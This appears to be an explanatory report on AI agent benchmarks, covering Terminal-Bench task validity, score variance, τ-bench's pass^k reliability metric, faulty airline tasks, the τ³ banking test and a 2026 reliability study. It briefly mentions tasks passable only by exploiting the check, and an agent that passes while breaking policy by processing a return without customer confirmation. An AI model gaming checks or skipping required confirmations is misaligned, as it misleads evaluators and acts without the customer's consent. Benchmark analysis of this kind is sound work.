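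Repairs can also make a benchmark harder. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* finds that 47 of the 125 submitted Terminal-Bench tasks that no agent passed honestly don't demonstrate real difficulty. Fourteen had a broken reference solution, eight were limited by the testing equipment, four could be passed only by exploiting the check, and 21 had no proof that they could be solved. Counting these tasks as hard would understate what agents can do, but replacing them with sound, difficult ones wouldn't necessarily raise scores.

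### τ-bench: succeeding every time

An agent's score also varies by chance from run to run. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites an analysis of 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, in which an agent's score could change by up to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers chose. This variation doesn't bias the score of one randomly chosen run, but a record is often the best of many runs, so records tend to rise as developers submit more runs, even if the agents don't improve.

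Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, designed *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) to measure whether an agent succeeds repeatedly. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change a database. A language model plays the customer from a hidden description of what the customer wants.

In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can only make the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain both amounts. The check requires this exact outcome but doesn't otherwise restrict the conversation, so an agent can pass even if it breaks the rules, for instance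 by processing the return without asking the customer to confirm.

Yao and colleagues introduced passᵏ, the chance that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The estimate for one task is the share of all possible sets of *k* recorded attempts that contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts, 6 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so pass² is 60%. The estimated chance of at least one success in two attempts is 100%, because with only one failure, every pair includes a success.

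If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, an agent with a 90% success rate would pass a task eight times in a row 0.9⁸ = 43% of the time. This rate, called pass⁸, would be 90% if the agent always passed nine tasks in ten and always failed the tenth. Its pass⁸ is therefore between 43% and 90%, and is closer to 43% the more evenly its failures are spread across tasks.

GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task on all eight attempts (pass⁸) was just under 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass⁸ would have been about 2%, so it did some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. Yao and colleagues read 36 of its failures and found that 55% involved wrong details in a tool call or wrong information for the customer, 25% involved wrong decisions about the rules, and 19% left part of a request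 undone.

The table gives the best scores on τ-bench and its banking successor:

| Date | Tasks | Best success rate on one attempt | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Shop, 115 tasks | 61.2% | GPT-4o |
| June 2024 | Airline, 50 tasks | 35.2% | GPT-4o |
| 2025 | Airline, 50 tasks | 56.0% | o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 2026 | Airline, 26 sound tasks | 83.1% | Not named on Princeton's page |
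| March 2026 | Banking | 25.5% | GPT-5.2 |
| May 2026 | Banking | 37.4% | Not named |

Much of the apparent gain on the airline tasks comes from removing faulty ones. According to Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Some answer keys required actions that the airline's policy forbids, and some tasks asked for flights on past dates. An agent that completed 80% of the sound tasks and 30% of the faulty ones would score 56% on the full set and 80% on the clean set, a gain of 24 points (1.15 in log-odds) without any change to the agent.

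In June 2025, Sierra released τ²-bench, in which the agent must guide a user who can also act. In March 2026, Sierra released τ³-bench, which added voice calls and a banking test, and repaired many of the older tasks. Its latest addition, Hyper-τ-bench, tests agents that build other agents.

The banking test in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to search about 700 linked documents for the rules. Leading models routinely exceed 80% on the older tasks, according to Sierra, but the best model at the banking test's launch completed 25.5% of tasks on one attempt and 9.3% in all four attempts. Giving it the right documents raised the single-attempt rate to about 40%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. By 13 May, the best single-attempt score was 37.4%, according to Barres, one of the test's developers.

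### Did reliability rise as fast as accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions and the 26 sound airline tasks. They scored each agent on consistency between runs, robustness to reworded instructions and tool faults, and how well its stated confidence predicted its success. Reliability is the average of these three scores.

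Accuracy climbed over those 24 months, but reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Newer models judged their overall chance of success better and broke fewer rules on τ-bench. But they were only slightly more consistent, and on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were right. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as large ones.

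Most agents coped well with tool faults but less well with reworded instructions. On Princeton's dashboard for GAIA, the question set by Mialon and colleagues, one agent answered 68.5% of the questions correctly but kept only 77% of that accuracy after rewording, which left it at about 53%. The most accurate agent fell from 79.2% to about 70%.

The finding that reliability barely rose depends on how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. For each task, they calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of the five runs that succeeded. The result is 1 whether all five runs succeed or all five fail. On GAIA, an agent with 79.2% accuracy and one with 12.9% both have a consistency of 0.84.

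The weaker agent answered at most 12.9% of the questions correctly in all five runs. The two published figures for the stronger agent imply that it answered between 59% and 74% correctly in all five. By this measure, pass⁵, agents have become much more dependable for users who need the right answer every time. But the share of tasks with mixed results has hardly improved, and is still 17% to 25% for the stronger agent.

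The study also covers only two benchmarks, with one scaffold each. Rabanser and colleagues set the models to vary their output as little as possible wherever the software allowed, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.
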